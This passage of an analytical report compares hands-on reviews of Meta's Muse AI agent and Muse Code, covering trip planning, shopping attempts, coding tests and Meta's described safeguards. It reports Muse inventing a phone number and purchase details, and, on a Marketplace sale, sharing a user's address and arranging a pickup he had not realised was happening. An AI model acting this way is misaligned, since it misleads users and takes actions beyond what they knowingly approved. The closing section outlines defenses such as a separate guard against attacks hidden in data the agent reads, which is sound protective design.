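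If the listed closing times were right, all three restaurants met his condition. The one that closes at ten might still be a poor choice for someone arriving at half past nine, since kitchens often stop taking orders early. TWiT advises readers to check the hours in a maps app or on the restaurant's site, because Muse can make things up, as it did with a phone number in an earlier review. TWiT doesn't report whether Sargent checked the hours himself, whether the prices were current or whether he ate at any of the three.

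Wright's restaurant search had gone wrong over price. Sargent guarded against that by asking for prices in the table, so he could compare them before choosing a place. He also asked only for a list, so he could pick another restaurant without canceling anything if one turned out to be too expensive or closed.

### The day trip

The day trip is the episode's best example of an agent working in a loop, because Muse had to satisfy several conditions that affected one another. A farther destination uses more gas, which leaves less money for lunch, and a stop that is closed on Saturday can make the whole route less worthwhile.

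Sargent could follow some of the work in Muse's activity view, which showed the agent searching, checking and narrowing its options. TWiT reports the main choices and the result but not every step, so the order of steps below is partly inferred.

1. **Constraints.** Sargent wanted a Saturday trip for two, within a two-hour drive, for less than $200 including gas, food and tickets. Every stop had to be open that day, and he wanted an itinerary he could share. Muse also needed his location, which he gave only as "me".
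2. **Search.** Muse looked for places within reach and found more than one possible route.
3. **Weather check.** Some of the options looked rainier than others. Muse chose the Columbia River Gorge, a canyon between Oregon and Washington.
4. **Stops.** It filled the route with scenic stops, a fish hatchery, lunch at a place with gluten-free options, and a farm. If one of these had been closed on Saturday, Muse would have had to go back and search for a replacement.
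5. **Costs.** It added up gas, a $10 parking permit, food, and fruit and cider. The total came to about $130.
6. **Itinerary.** It put the plan into a PDF with photos.

Sargent's request didn't mention the weather, so Muse added that condition itself. This was sensible for a day spent largely outdoors, and it was an efficient way to narrow the search, since a single forecast can rule out a whole area while opening hours have to be looked up for each stop. But forecasts change, and a route chosen early in the week could turn out to be rainy on Saturday. Muse's scheduling feature could have rechecked the forecast on Friday evening, but TWiT doesn't mention Sargent asking for that.

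The budget left plenty of room for error. Muse estimated about $120 for everything except the parking permit. If those costs had been 50% higher, the whole trip would have come to $190, still under the limit. TWiT lists no ticket costs, presumably because none of the stops charged admission. If one did, the budget had $70 to spare.

The opening hours were less certain. Sargent had told Muse to check them, but the listings could have been out of date, and a farm might well change its hours in the autumn. TWiT doesn't report what evidence Muse gave for the hours, whether Sargent confirmed them or whether he took the trip.

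| What Sargent asked for | What Muse gave him | What he would still have to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Within a two-hour drive | A route through the Columbia River Gorge | Driving times on a Saturday |
| Under $200 for two | An estimate of about $130 | Prices for gas and lunch |
| Every stop open that day | Scenic stops, a hatchery, lunch and a farm | Hours at the hatchery, restaurant and farm |
| An itinerary to share | A PDF with photos | Nothing, once he had opened it |

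Confirming all this might take ten or fifteen minutes with the PDF and a map open. Planning the same day from scratch would probably take most people longer, so Muse could save time even for a user who checks everything. TWiT doesn't say how long Muse took.

Sargent received his options in a single document, which was much more usable than the long chat Wright had to scroll back through to compare flights. This may be partly because Sargent specified the form of the answer in each of his simple and hard jobs: one line per story, a table of restaurants, an itinerary to share, and a page with one big button. Wright doesn't mention asking for his flights in a table.

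Sargent's trip also left Muse more room for error, because many routes would have made for a pleasant Saturday and Muse could drop any that caused trouble. Wright, however, needed specific flights on specific dates, and only United could tell him how many miles he had.

### A counter for glasses of water

For the other hard task, Sargent asked for a simple web page to track how many glasses of water he drank each day, with one big button to add a glass. Muse gave the work to a helper agent, and a couple of minutes later Sargent had a working page. Muse saved it in his Library, where it keeps Artifacts.

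The page had the big button and three things Sargent hadn't requested: a smaller button to undo a mistaken tap, a daily goal he could change, and a chart of the past seven days. The undo button is a good addition, because without it one mistaken tap would make the day's count wrong. The goal and the chart are more a matter of taste. He had asked for something simple, and each extra feature is one more thing that can break.

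Sargent left the page and came back, and the count was still there. This is the clearest check TWiT reports for any of the six jobs. It was also a good one to choose, because an agent could easily build a counter that looks finished but doesn't save the count, which would then be lost when the user closed the page.

Other parts of the page take more than an afternoon to test, because the count has to reset to zero each day and the chart has to put each day's total in the right place. TWiT doesn't report whether Sargent was still using the page a week later or whether he opened it on a second device.

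The job was easy for a coding agent in 2026, but someone who can't program got a small custom tool by typing one sentence. If the attempt had failed, he would have lost only a few minutes.

### Captain Toast and the hot dog debate

For the first odd task, Sargent renamed his Muse from Marshall to Captain Toast and told it to talk like a 1940s radio announcer. Muse changed its style immediately. When he asked for a picture of Captain Toast at the radio desk, it made one and added a caption that fit the character.

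An ordinary chatbot can imitate a radio announcer just as well, but Meta says Muse keeps a customization like this in later conversations until the user changes it. If so, Captain Toast might also have delivered the Thursday news brief. TWiT doesn't report how long Sargent kept the character, or whether the new style affected Muse's work on other jobs.

Sargent then asked for a two-minute podcast in which a pair of hosts debate whether hot dogs count as sandwiches. Muse scripted the argument and made an audio episode from it, "The Great Debate", with two voices. He found it entertaining but didn't think Muse was ready to replace him. As a podcast host, he can judge this task better than most reviewers, but he also has a personal stake in whether Muse could do his job.

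Muse wrote a script, generated two voices and delivered one audio file, all from a single request. TWiT doesn't give the episode's actual length. Two minutes is only about 300 words at a normal speaking pace, so the job shows little about whether Muse could keep a longer program interesting.

The two odd tasks were the safest in the episode because neither had a right answer and Sargent could judge the results by looking and listening.

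### The shopping cart

TWiT's episode page lists "a shopping cart that stops for his approval" among the jobs. This suggests that Muse put goods in an online cart and then waited for Sargent's approval before paying, which is the behavior Meta promises.

The episode page and the summary don't name the store or the goods, and neither reports whether Sargent went ahead with the purchase. The store was probably not Amazon, because Amazon was already blocking Muse.

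If Muse stopped as described, the safeguard worked once, in a trial where Sargent was watching for it. As with Wright's restaurant booking, the protection depends on what Muse shows the user when it stops. A shopper needs to see at least the items, the quantities and the total with delivery. A wrong size, or a subscription in place of a single order, is easy to miss on a small screen.

### What Muse remembered about Sargent

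Muse's memory impressed Sargent most. He didn't mention gluten in his ramen or day-trip requests, but Muse took his diet into account in both. TWiT says Muse already had this information, and that the trip plan more generally drew on context he hadn't typed into the request.

TWiT doesn't report when Sargent told Muse about his diet. A diet is fairly easy to apply because it matters whenever the user asks for a restaurant. None of Sargent's tasks required Muse to connect a passing remark with a less obviously related request.

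Remembering the diet also didn't guarantee suitable food. Ramen noodles normally contain wheat, and so does most of the soy sauce in the broth. A restaurant could offer rice noodles in a soup that still contains gluten. For someone with celiac disease, this matters far more than the closing time, and calling the restaurant would be worthwhile. TWiT doesn't report whether Sargent confirmed the gluten-free options.

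New users will probably get less from Muse on the first day, when it has no past conversations to draw on. Someone who copied Sargent's ramen request word for word might get three restaurants where they couldn't eat anything. New users will still find Muse easy to start using. Radochia (2026), in *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, liked being greeted by a mascot rather than an intimidating blank page, and Bell (2026), in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, found very little learning curve after a few days of testing.

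A new user can tell Muse about a diet in one sentence, but may struggle to think of everything else that might matter, such as a usual budget, a car with a short range or a partner who hates hiking. An established user has probably mentioned several of these details in passing. Sargent's results therefore show what Muse can do for someone it already has information about, and a newcomer would have to write longer requests to get the same quality.

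Memory also creates a risk for regular users. Once Muse has included gluten-free options ten times, the user may stop mentioning the diet and checking for it, and could then miss a lapse until the food arrives. Wright found that Muse lapsed on his price range.

### What Sargent would delegate

Sargent recommended Muse for code, websites, small tools and research, but for now he would rather buy things, talk to other people and manage relationships himself.

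This division is based more on the harm a mistake could do than on where Muse failed. TWiT reports no failed purchase, and no job in which Muse wrote to anyone on Sargent's behalf. A bad list of restaurants wastes a few minutes, but a tactless email stays in someone else's inbox. The note that Muse left in one of Wright's email drafts supports the caution about messages.

His recommendation on code rests on narrower evidence, one page with a few buttons. That is good evidence that Muse can build similar pages, but little evidence of how well it would handle larger programs with many files, where a change in one place can break something in another.

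Research also needs more care than "go ahead" might suggest. TWiT's *Nine Billion Knobs* (2026), the episode from a week earlier, explains why a chatbot can sound confident and still be wrong, and why it can answer the same question differently each time. Muse uses the same kind of model, so a second ramen search might have produced three other restaurants, or the same three with different hours.

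TWiT advises beginners to start with jobs they can redo or undo, such as research and reminders, and suggests that the first be a boring errand they have been putting off. It also advises them to check any result that matters, leave approvals on for purchases and sending emails, and look through the activity log now and then.

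## Why did other reviewers of Muse reach different verdicts?

Reviewers reached different verdicts mostly because they gave Muse different jobs. Those who used it to sort email, follow the news or hunt for bargains tended to like it, while those who tried to buy things with it usually came away frustrated. But at least one reviewer got Muse to order groceries, and some simple research went wrong. Reviewers also disagreed about what counts as help.

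Eli Tan of *The New York Times* called Muse "the most useful AI app I have ever used" after dozens of everyday tasks, according to The Week's digest of reviews, *Muse* (2026). By contrast, PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help* describes three errands from launch week, none of which Muse finished. Wright, who never got his flights, would probably agree with PYMNTS, while Sargent's view is closer to Tan's.

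### Email, news and reminders

Reviewers consistently praised Muse's work with email. Lance Ulanoff, in TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, had Muse find an important message he had missed, draft a reply, and send it after he and Muse edited it together. Radochia, who used the free plan for a week, gets many publicity emails and wanted to see the ones offering products for review. Muse found an important one he had overlooked, and it also tracks whether he has answered and what the agencies wrote back.

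*First Impression of Muse*, a report on the day after launch from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, describes a search across four Gmail accounts. The writer needed the exact date of a 2023 family move for tax purposes. A flight ticket would show it, but the writer didn't know which account held the ticket. Claude and ChatGPT had each let the writer connect only one account, while Muse could search all four at once.

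When Muse finds an important email that a reviewer had missed, the reviewer can see its value immediately, but finding the emails Muse overlooked would mean reading the whole inbox by hand. These trials are therefore decent evidence that Muse finds useful messages, but very little evidence about how many it misses.

Radochia also had Muse scan eBay twice a day for vintage electronics. The first list was poor, with items in bad condition or not quite what he collects. He told Muse to show only fixed-price items that were new in the box or in excellent condition, newest first. After that it worked perfectly and saved him about 30 minutes of searching a night. He would have written a different review if he had judged Muse on its first list.

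Elton Jones was just as pleased in Tom's Guide's *I used Muse to automate 10 tasks, from reminders to trip alerts*, whose headline expresses amazement at how well Muse handled everything. But reminders and trip alerts are forgiving tasks, because Muse only has to watch a date or a piece of information and send a message at the right time, usually without paying anyone.

Some research that looked easy still went wrong. MBI Deep Dives gave Muse a couple of podcast episodes and asked for the key points, but Muse worked from press coverage instead of the episodes themselves. MBI Deep Dives then told it to go through the actual podcast and pick the ten most interesting quotes, which it delivered the next morning. The review doesn't report checking the quotes against the recording, which would be worth doing given the earlier mistake.

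### Restaurants and travel

Muse did reasonably well at finding restaurants for both Sargent and Wright, though the menu prices put Wright off. Results for travel planning varied more and depended heavily on the form of the answer.

MBI Deep Dives asked Muse to find an Airbnb near Mendocino, California, for eight adults from 26 to 31 December. Muse opened the site in its browser, entered the place, dates and number of guests, and read the results. It then presented the options in what the review calls a wall of text. A user could accept Muse's recommendation without looking at the listings, but few people would do that for a family holiday. The alternative, clicking through every listing, saves little time over using Airbnb directly.

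Wright's flight options had been just as hard to compare. Sargent had asked for an itinerary he could share and didn't have this problem, but three trials are too few to prove that his request made the difference.

As a test, the writer told Muse to book the first Airbnb on the list, then declined to pay when the site asked for payment. Muse explained only then that it couldn't have completed the booking anyway, because Airbnb requires an account. Airbnb set that requirement, but Muse could have mentioned it before the payment step. Wright had also learned about the airlines' refund forms too late.

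Muse did better when the writer asked whether the same house was cheaper elsewhere. It found two other listings, checked them and reported that both were inactive.

### The invented phone number

TWiT's advice to check Muse's facts refers to an early review in which Muse gave a restaurant phone number and later wrote that it had made the number up. It is unclear which review that was, what the reviewer had asked for, or what prompted the correction.

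The admission is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a language model will sometimes apologize for a correct answer when the user is annoyed. Calling the number would be a better check, and so would looking for it on the pages Muse had opened. A phone number is easy to test, but a user might not notice a made-up closing time until they arrive and find the restaurant closed.

Muse has made similar errors with shopping. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reports that, according to internal Meta posts, Muse made up information about purchases. Meta's staff had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but a collection of complaints can't show how often these errors happen.

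A wrong detail can also come from old data. MBI Deep Dives asked Muse for a winter jacket, chose a Patagonia one from its suggestions and told Muse to buy it. Muse then reported that the discount it had shown was no longer available. It had used "a catalog search and wider web sweep". MBI Deep Dives took this to mean a product list that retailers upload to Meta for advertising and may update only once a day.

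An outdated price and an invented one look the same to a shopper. Muse could avoid outdated prices by opening the store's page before recommending anything. Invented prices are harder to prevent, because a model can still write the wrong number just after reading the right page.

### Purchases and bookings

Purchases and bookings produced the widest range of results. The table puts Wright's two bookings beside the other reviewers' attempts.

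| Job | Reviewer | How far Muse got | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | Eli Tan | Ordered them | No problem reported |
| Restaurant table in Manhattan | Wright | Booked it | Menu over budget |
| Deodorant from Amazon | MBI Deep Dives | Ready to pay | Slow delivery, so the writer canceled |
| House on Airbnb | MBI Deep Dives | Payment page | Airbnb required an account |
| Jacket from Patagonia | MBI Deep Dives | Chose one | Discount had ended |
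| Chipotle bowl through DoorDash | MBI Deep Dives | Login | Google's identity check kept repeating |
| Toilet paper from Amazon | PYMNTS | Not completed | Setup and checkout |
| Pizza from Domino's | PYMNTS | Not completed | Setup and checkout |
| Restaurant table through Resy | PYMNTS | Not completed | Setup and checkout |
| Holiday flights | Wright | United's login | United rejected the login |

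PYMNTS, a news site that covers payments, blames the setup and checkout for its three failed orders, not the AI's reasoning. Muse needed the reviewer's Amazon login, provided through a secure link, before it could see past orders. Gmail and Calendar each required a separate authorization. Muse then routed payment through Link, a checkout system from the payments company Stripe, but none of the three orders went through. PYMNTS doesn't describe the last step of each attempt, so Muse may also have made mistakes.

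Amazon gives the closest match between two reviewers. In the same week that PYMNTS failed to reorder six rolls of toilet paper, MBI Deep Dives' writer got as far as approving the payment for a deodorant. The writer stopped because Muse's choice would arrive on 15 September, while Amazon's own app offered the same product within two days. Amazon had let Muse in, and Muse had picked a slow option. (Nobody could easily repeat either trial after 20 September, when Amazon began blocking Muse.)

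The DoorDash order failed before any payment. The writer asked Muse to log in with a Google account, and Google warned that someone was trying to get in. The writer confirmed that the attempt was genuine and Muse tried again, but the same thing happened. The writer gave up after three rounds.

### Does the outside site decide the result?

A simple explanation would be that Muse does well when the work stays on its own computer or in connected apps, and badly when it depends on an outside website. Siegler (2026) supports the first half in *Meta's Amusing Muse*. He used Muse "quite a bit", found it "pretty great" and considered its connections to other services the real key. It can work with Google's services, the iPhone's calendar and Meta's own platforms from the first day.

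The second half of the explanation is too broad, because Muse searched eBay and Airbnb, both outside sites, without trouble. The failures with DoorDash and United both involved a check on who was logging in. An explanation limited to logins and payments fits the table better than one about outside sites in general.

Even that version has exceptions, the clearest being Tan's grocery order. The explanation still holds if he ordered from a store that had an agreement with Meta, but The Week doesn't name the store.

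Tan also had Muse call his dental insurer. Muse gave his member ID, answered a security question, waited on hold and transferred him to the representative. So Muse passed an identity check at an outside company, probably because telephone checks mostly require facts, and Tan had supplied them.

TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (2026) describes a September experiment in which people placed some of Muse's phone calls. Meta ran the experiment on half of its own employees, so it probably didn't affect Tan. But a user who is told only that a call succeeded can't be sure that the AI made it.

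A sale on Facebook Marketplace went wrong in the opposite way. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes how Muse negotiated with a buyer on behalf of a user named Matt Robb, agreed a price, shared his address and arranged a pickup. Robb hadn't realized anyone was coming. Because Meta owns Marketplace, no outside site blocked Muse, and it handled every step of the sale. It is unclear whether Muse exceeded its permissions or Robb had already authorized these actions.

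Access to the site therefore helps predict whether Muse can finish a job, but it is a poor predictor of whether the user will be happy with the result, as Robb's sale and the slow deodorant task show.

### Plans, habits and standards

Paid plans explain little of the reviewers' early disagreement. Radochia and MBI Deep Dives both used the free plan and reached quite different conclusions about Muse's value. In September, Meta hadn't yet promised subscribers a better model, and a higher usage limit wouldn't have given anyone access to DoorDash through Muse.

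The limit could still affect what reviewers try. The newsletter's writer used 81% of a week's free allowance in roughly a day of heavy testing, and would probably have had to pay or stop the next day. Radochia's news feed, eBay scans and email jobs used about 6% a day, which would leave him with more than half his allowance at the end of the week.

Stored preferences explain more of the difference in verdicts. The launch-week reviewers used Muse when it had little stored information about them, and Radochia's eBay list improved as soon as he explained his taste. But more personal history won't stop Google from challenging a login.

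The choice of task matters at least as much, because some tasks leave almost no time to save. PYMNTS timed its toilet paper order on Amazon at less than 30 seconds without Muse. If setup took ten minutes, the user would have to reorder more than twenty times to recover that time, even if Muse then worked flawlessly and needed no attention. Radochia's search had been taking 30 minutes a night, so the user could recover the same ten minutes on the first evening.

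MBI Deep Dives suspected that AI companies focus too much on jobs that existing apps already do well. The other reviews support this fairly well. Most people have no good app for searching four inboxes, while anyone with an Amazon account can already buy deodorant quickly.

Reviewers also compared Muse with different things. Wright lost patience with its slow replies. The newsletter's writer found it fast, partly because the writer had been trying Instinct, a rival agent that took an hour to answer the same Airbnb request. Muse may also have run at different speeds for the two reviewers, since their trials were weeks apart.

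Other reviewers were more concerned with issues such as privacy than with speed or completed jobs. Reece Rogers of *Wired* found Muse's browsing "genuinely impressive", according to The Week, but wondered whether it was meant more for collecting his data than for helping him.

### A trial after Muse Wonder

Jonathan Bell (2026) wrote *Extended musings on Meta Muse* for the design magazine *Wallpaper\** on 28 November. He had used Muse for a couple of weeks, so he started about a month after Meta released Muse Wonder. Karissa Bell, who tested Muse for Engadget in September, is a different reviewer.

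The date doesn't settle which model he used, because Meta had planned to bring Muse Wonder to the app in stages.

Jonathan Bell was wary of Muse. He describes a general consensus that it can overstep with people, intrude on conversations, defer too much to its user and invent busywork around tasks that didn't exist before. Because he presents this as the common view, it is hard to tell what he saw himself from what he had heard.

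Ulanoff had looked at much the same behavior in September and liked it. He considered proactivity Muse's defining feature and enjoyed being reminded of things he might have forgotten. A reminder about an email is welcome if the user missed something important but a nuisance if they ignored it on purpose, and Muse may be unable to tell which happened from the inbox alone.

A stronger model might guess better, but it might also find more things to bring up, and Meta would have to decide how often Muse should interrupt. Some users will want a setting for that more than a new model.

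## How did Muse Code compare with Claude Code in Journal du Net's test?

Journal du Net reportedly found Muse Code as good as Claude Code at hunting bugs, but thought its visual output looked dated. Both verdicts come from a second-hand summary that leaves out the code, the prompts, the number of bugs, the time and the cost. The summary also doesn't describe what Muse Code designed or say why it looked dated.

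Both verdicts could plausibly be right. An agent can often confirm a bug by running the code, but a page that looks ten years old produces no error message. The same model could therefore get different results on the two jobs even if it was equally thorough on both.

### Finding a bug

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of €50 or more, but charges for delivery when a customer spends exactly €50. An agent might look for the cause like this.

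1. It searches the project for the delivery rule and finds a line that waives the fee when the total is greater than 50.
2. It writes a small test with an order of exactly €50 and runs it. The test fails, so the bug is real.
3. It changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" and runs the test again, and this time it passes.
4. It runs the project's other tests in case the change broke something else.

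A weaker model may need six attempts to produce the same corrected line that a stronger one produces in two. A reviewer who looks only at that line would call the models equal.

Tools rated "equal" could also have found very different bugs. A reviewer can count the bugs an agent reports, but needs a list of the bugs in the code to count the ones it missed. The reviewer can get such a list by planting bugs or by using an old version of a project whose bugs the programmers later fixed. If a reviewer planted ten bugs, each tool could find seven, with only four in common. Their scores would be identical, but a programmer who ran both tools would catch all ten.

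The summary of Journal du Net's test has no information about false alarms from either tool, but these matter too because they take time to dismiss. If both tools found the same seven bugs, but one gave eight warnings and the other gave forty, the first would have raised one false alarm and the second 33. At ten minutes per false alarm, the user would lose ten minutes with the first tool and five and a half hours with the second.

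Some bugs are hard to confirm by running code. If a discount cuts a customer's basket from €55 to €49, whether delivery should still be free depends on what the shop's owner intended, which can't be determined from the code. Other bugs depend on timing and appear once in a thousand runs, so a test can pass despite the bug.

### Why a working page can look dated

Parts of a web page are as easy to check as a delivery rule. A program can confirm that a button works and that the text fits on a phone screen and stands out from the background, but a page can pass all these checks and still look dated.

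A language model may produce a "dated" page because it learned from pages made over many years, and the most common layout in its training data may be one that designers have since abandoned. If the prompt asks only for "a home page for a bakery", the model has to choose the fonts, colors and spacing itself, and it may default to common ones. It is unclear whether this explains the page Journal du Net saw.

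Training may widen the gap, because Meta trained Muse Spark 1.2 partly on the model's own good attempts at jobs inside Muse Code. Automated tests can sort good bug fixes from bad ones, thousands at a time, but a person or another model has to judge a page design, which is slower and brings in the judge's taste. Meta's launch post for Muse Wonder describes software work as tracking requirements, changing code, and testing and revising it repeatedly. That describes bug fixing well, but a designer also has to decide what would look right.

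An agent can partly check how a page looks by giving the model a screenshot. Both Muse Wonder Full and Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's mid-range model, accept images. A screenshot should help a model notice overlapping text or a missing picture, but it would help less with a dated style, because the model judging the layout also chose it.

Meta's best public evidence of the model's visual ability is a demonstration in the same post, in which Muse Wonder builds a playable 3D kitchen game from images that the user can change. The model can evidently do elaborate visual work, at least in an example that Meta picked. But the images already determined part of the game's look, so a reviewer who types one sentence and supplies no pictures may get a much plainer result from the same model.

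It would therefore help to know how much Journal du Net's prompt specified. If the reviewer gave both tools the same vague request and only Muse Code's page looked old, Claude Code produces better designs by default, which is an advantage for someone who can't design. If the reviewer supplied a layout and Muse Code didn't follow it, that would be more serious, because the tool would have failed to follow instructions.

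A user sees a dated page immediately and can ask for another version, perhaps with a link to a site they like, but a missed bug can stay in the software for months. For a company whose designers already supply the layouts, Journal du Net's finding that the two tools were equal on bugs would matter more than its finding about design. A shop owner building a first website alone might reasonably care more about the look.

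### Which models did the test compare?

It is not known which models Muse Code and Claude Code ran in the test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came out on 28 September, and Claude Opus 5.5 is stronger and more expensive. LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026), an analysis published by a French site for IT professionals the day after Meta's launch, put the new Meta models level with Sonnet 5.5 on paper but not ahead of Opus 5.5.

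If Journal du Net tested Muse Wonder Full against Sonnet 5.5, a draw on bugs is about what you would expect from those scores. A draw against Opus 5.5 would be better than expected for Meta. If Muse Code was running the older Muse Spark 1.3, a draw might mean only that the bugs were too easy to separate the tools.

On 16 October, Le Recul's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 contre Muse Wonder Full* (2026) reported that no public trial had yet compared those two models directly. This is weak evidence that Journal du Net either published its test later in the month or used a different pair of models, since Le Recul may have missed the review.

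Anthropic has since released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. October's draw would therefore be a poor guide to how the same test would turn out in December with the latest Claude model.

### Time and price

Le Recul cites independent measurements by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which tested Muse Wonder Full in Muse Code and Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code. Their scores were nearly identical, but Muse Wonder Full took 29 minutes per task on average and Sonnet 5.5 took 87.

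Few people work quite like that. The difference matters less when a programmer starts a long job before lunch or runs several at once. It matters most when someone has to wait for each answer before deciding what to do next, as often happens when tracking down a bug.

Whether Muse Code is cheaper depends on the model. The last column in the table gives the price of the earlier example session, with two million input tokens, 100,000 output tokens and no discount for repeated text.

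| Model | Coding tool | Cheapest monthly plan with the tool | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Example session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Muse Code | $5 | $1.25 / $4.25 | About $2.90 |
| Muse Wonder | Muse Code | $5 | $4 / $20 | $10 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Muse Code | $50 | Not sold by the token | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | $20 | $2 / $10 | $5 |

Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much per token as Muse Wonder, though the two models rarely use the same number of tokens for a job. A subscription that includes Muse Wonder costs a quarter as much as Claude Code, but has a small allowance of prompts. LeMagIT considered Meta's pricing and weak support for businesses handicaps for the new models.

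According to Le Recul, some subscribers reported problems with Muse Code in the first days of Muse Wonder, and the tool used up their allowances abnormally fast until Meta corrected it on 13 October. A reviewer who started on launch day could have run out of prompts early because of this and blamed the plan.

Le Recul recommended Sonnet 5.5 to most people. It described Muse Wonder Full as worth trying for someone who programs a lot, cares most about total speed and has no duty to keep the code confidential.

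### Journal du Net's September test of Kimi Code

Six weeks before the Muse Wonder launch, Journal du Net had compared Claude Code with another newcomer, Kimi Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In *Kimi Code peut-il vraiment remplacer Claude Code ?* ("Can Kimi Code really replace Claude Code?", 2026), Benjamin Polge starts by explaining that European companies were attracted by the promise of more use for the same subscription price.

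Polge first compared published benchmark results for Kimi K3, the model inside Kimi Code, with those of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. He concluded that Kimi K3 was close to both. In theory, it was better at tasks such as controlling a browser or a terminal, and weaker at writing code from scratch, deep reasoning and working on complex code bases. He considered it an excellent everyday model but thought Fable 5 kept a clear advantage on very complex tasks.

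That verdict gives a separate winner for each type of work, as the reported verdict on Muse Code does for bugs and looks. The outlet may have used a similar approach in October, but the tasks may have been different, and Polge may not have written both pieces.

Polge also compared the two tools in a table of 22 features. Ten are in both tools, eight only in Claude Code and four only in Kimi Code. Some of these differences may be only in name. The table lists a "YOLO" permission mode only for Kimi Code and a "Bypass" mode only for Claude Code, but both names normally refer to letting the agent act without asking first. Polge also marks Claude Code as unable to run in a code editor, although Scripps AI Enablement lists an editor version.

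*Muse Code vs Claude Code*, a blog post by the software vendor Composio, used the same method on Meta's tool and counted seven wins for Claude Code, four for Muse Code and two draws. Claude Code's wins included Windows support, because Muse Code needs a Linux layer to run there, and extensions, because Muse Code supported them from the first day but had no community making them yet. Muse Code won on long unsupervised jobs, where Composio credited it for its recovery log and a 24-hour demonstration that used more than 1,000 tool calls.

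Muse Code ran only Muse Spark 1.2 at the time of the post, so Muse Wonder could change some of the results. More importantly, a win on Windows support counts as much in the total as a win on long jobs, and neither measures how many bugs a tool will find. A programmer with a Mac can ignore Windows support but may care a great deal about long jobs.

### Other trials of Muse Code

Kingy.ai, a site that paid for a Muse Code subscription, ran the closest thing to a second hands-on comparison in October. It had Muse Wonder Full work on small but real projects from launch day, according to Le Recul, which used these trials as one of its sources. Kingy.ai also tested Sonnet 5.5, but through Anthropic's service for developers. If it ran Sonnet without Claude Code, any difference could come from either the missing tool or the model.

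Le Recul also went through the comments in two launch discussions on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and kept only concrete accounts of use. There were 380 comments on Muse Wonder and 613 on Sonnet 5.5. Most people who reported trying Muse Wonder had used the standard model, because Muse Wonder Full was available only by subscription, and several said they regretted this. Users had also had more time to find faults in Sonnet 5.5, which had been out for seventeen days, compared with three for Muse Wonder Full.

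Composio mentions a trial in which Muse Code reviewed 222 pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting approval) in less than five minutes for ten cents. The testers still kept their main coding agent.

The price suggests that this was a light review. At the standard rate for Muse Spark 1.2, ten cents buys 80,000 input tokens if none of it is spent on output. That is about 360 tokens, or roughly 270 words of English prose, for each pull request. Ten cents would buy more with a discount for repeated text or on Meta's cheaper data-sharing tier, but Muse Code probably read little more than a title, a description and perhaps a short change in most cases. A review like that could be very useful for sorting a backlog. Finding a subtle bug usually means reading the surrounding files and running the code, as in the delivery example, and costs far more than the twentieth of a cent spent on each pull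 request here.

The Rundown's launch-day exercise used Muse Wonder, but it involved a workshop schedule and budget. The Rundown ran all three prompts in one conversation in headless mode, meaning a script operated Muse Code without its usual interface. Neither that exercise nor the pull-request trial asked Muse Code to design a page, so they provide no further evidence on whether its work looks dated.

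## What access did testers give Muse, and what protected them?

Wright connected his personal Gmail and Google Calendar to Muse, while Sargent reviewed its permissions, connectors and data controls before giving it any tasks. Both then relied mostly on safeguards that Meta itself had designed and described. Sargent's test included a stop for approval, but users can't see most of the other safeguards operating, so a trial without problems doesn't show whether they work.

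### What the testers connected

Wright thought access to Gmail and Calendar would give Muse some control over his data without much risk of catastrophe. He may have underestimated the risk with Gmail. Many online services send password resets by email, so anyone who can read an inbox can often get into other accounts. Meta lets users choose whether Muse can only read their email or also send it, but Wright doesn't report which he chose.

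He started by giving Muse access to two accounts. As the test went on, he also gave it his receipts, his flight details and, during manual takeover, his United login. Each step was reasonable, but by the end Muse had handled a good deal more than he first gave it.

Sargent checked Muse's permissions, connectors and data controls, according to TWiT. Under Permissions, a user can choose "Always ask" for connected apps, so that Muse prompts the user before every action in them. Web access has its own "Always ask" option, which prompts the user before every website. Connectors lists the linked services, each with separate permissions. Data controls has a switch for whether Meta can train its models on the user's interactions.

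TWiT reports only one of his choices, which was to keep training off. It doesn't list the services he had connected.

*Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) describes a more cautious setup. VentureBeat connected Muse to a Google Sheet in a personal account with no company systems attached. Nobody needed the spreadsheet, so little would have been lost if Muse had spoiled it. VentureBeat asked Muse to add deal data to one tab, and in nine seconds Muse wrote a row with the time, headline, source and link.

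Journal du Net gave Muse Code a different kind of access, because the program runs on the programmer's own machine. The safeguards Meta describes for Muse are built around Muse's cloud computer, so they may not cover Muse Code.

### How Meta says the safeguards work

Meta's employees were using Muse from early 2026. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) admits that giving it their inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned". Meta therefore designed the system assuming that someone may be attacking the agent through the data it reads.

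Suppose a user asks Muse to buy a $30 desk lamp from a shop where they have an account. According to Meta, the safeguards would work roughly like this.

1. The user types the shop's password into Muse's secure login screen. The password goes into separate storage on the user's virtual machine, outside the sealed-off compartment where the agent runs.
2. Muse opens the shop's site, and the software fills in the password without showing it to the model. Connected services work in a similar way. Columbus explains that the agent never holds the real access key, which the system inserts as a request leaves the machine.
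3. Sentinel, a separate guard that Muse can't override, checks each request before it reaches the internet. It can allow the request, block it or send it to the user for approval, as Axios reports. Constantin adds that Sentinel distinguishes reading from writing and grants permissions for a limited time. Loading the lamp's page is reading, while placing an order is writing.
4. Muse asks the user to approve the purchase. TWiT reports that purchases always need approval, and that by default Muse also asks before other important actions, such as sending email.
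5. The checkout system Link generates a card number for this purchase only. The shop never receives the user's real number, and a thief who later broke into its records would find a number that no longer worked.

A further set of models inspects the text going into and out of the main model, looking for signs of an attack.

These measures have limits even if they all work as Meta describes. Muse can log in without the model seeing the password, but it may then be able to see or change old orders and home addresses in the account. A one-time card number doesn't stop Muse from buying the wrong item, though Meta says that Link's purchase protection includes free returns on eligible purchases.

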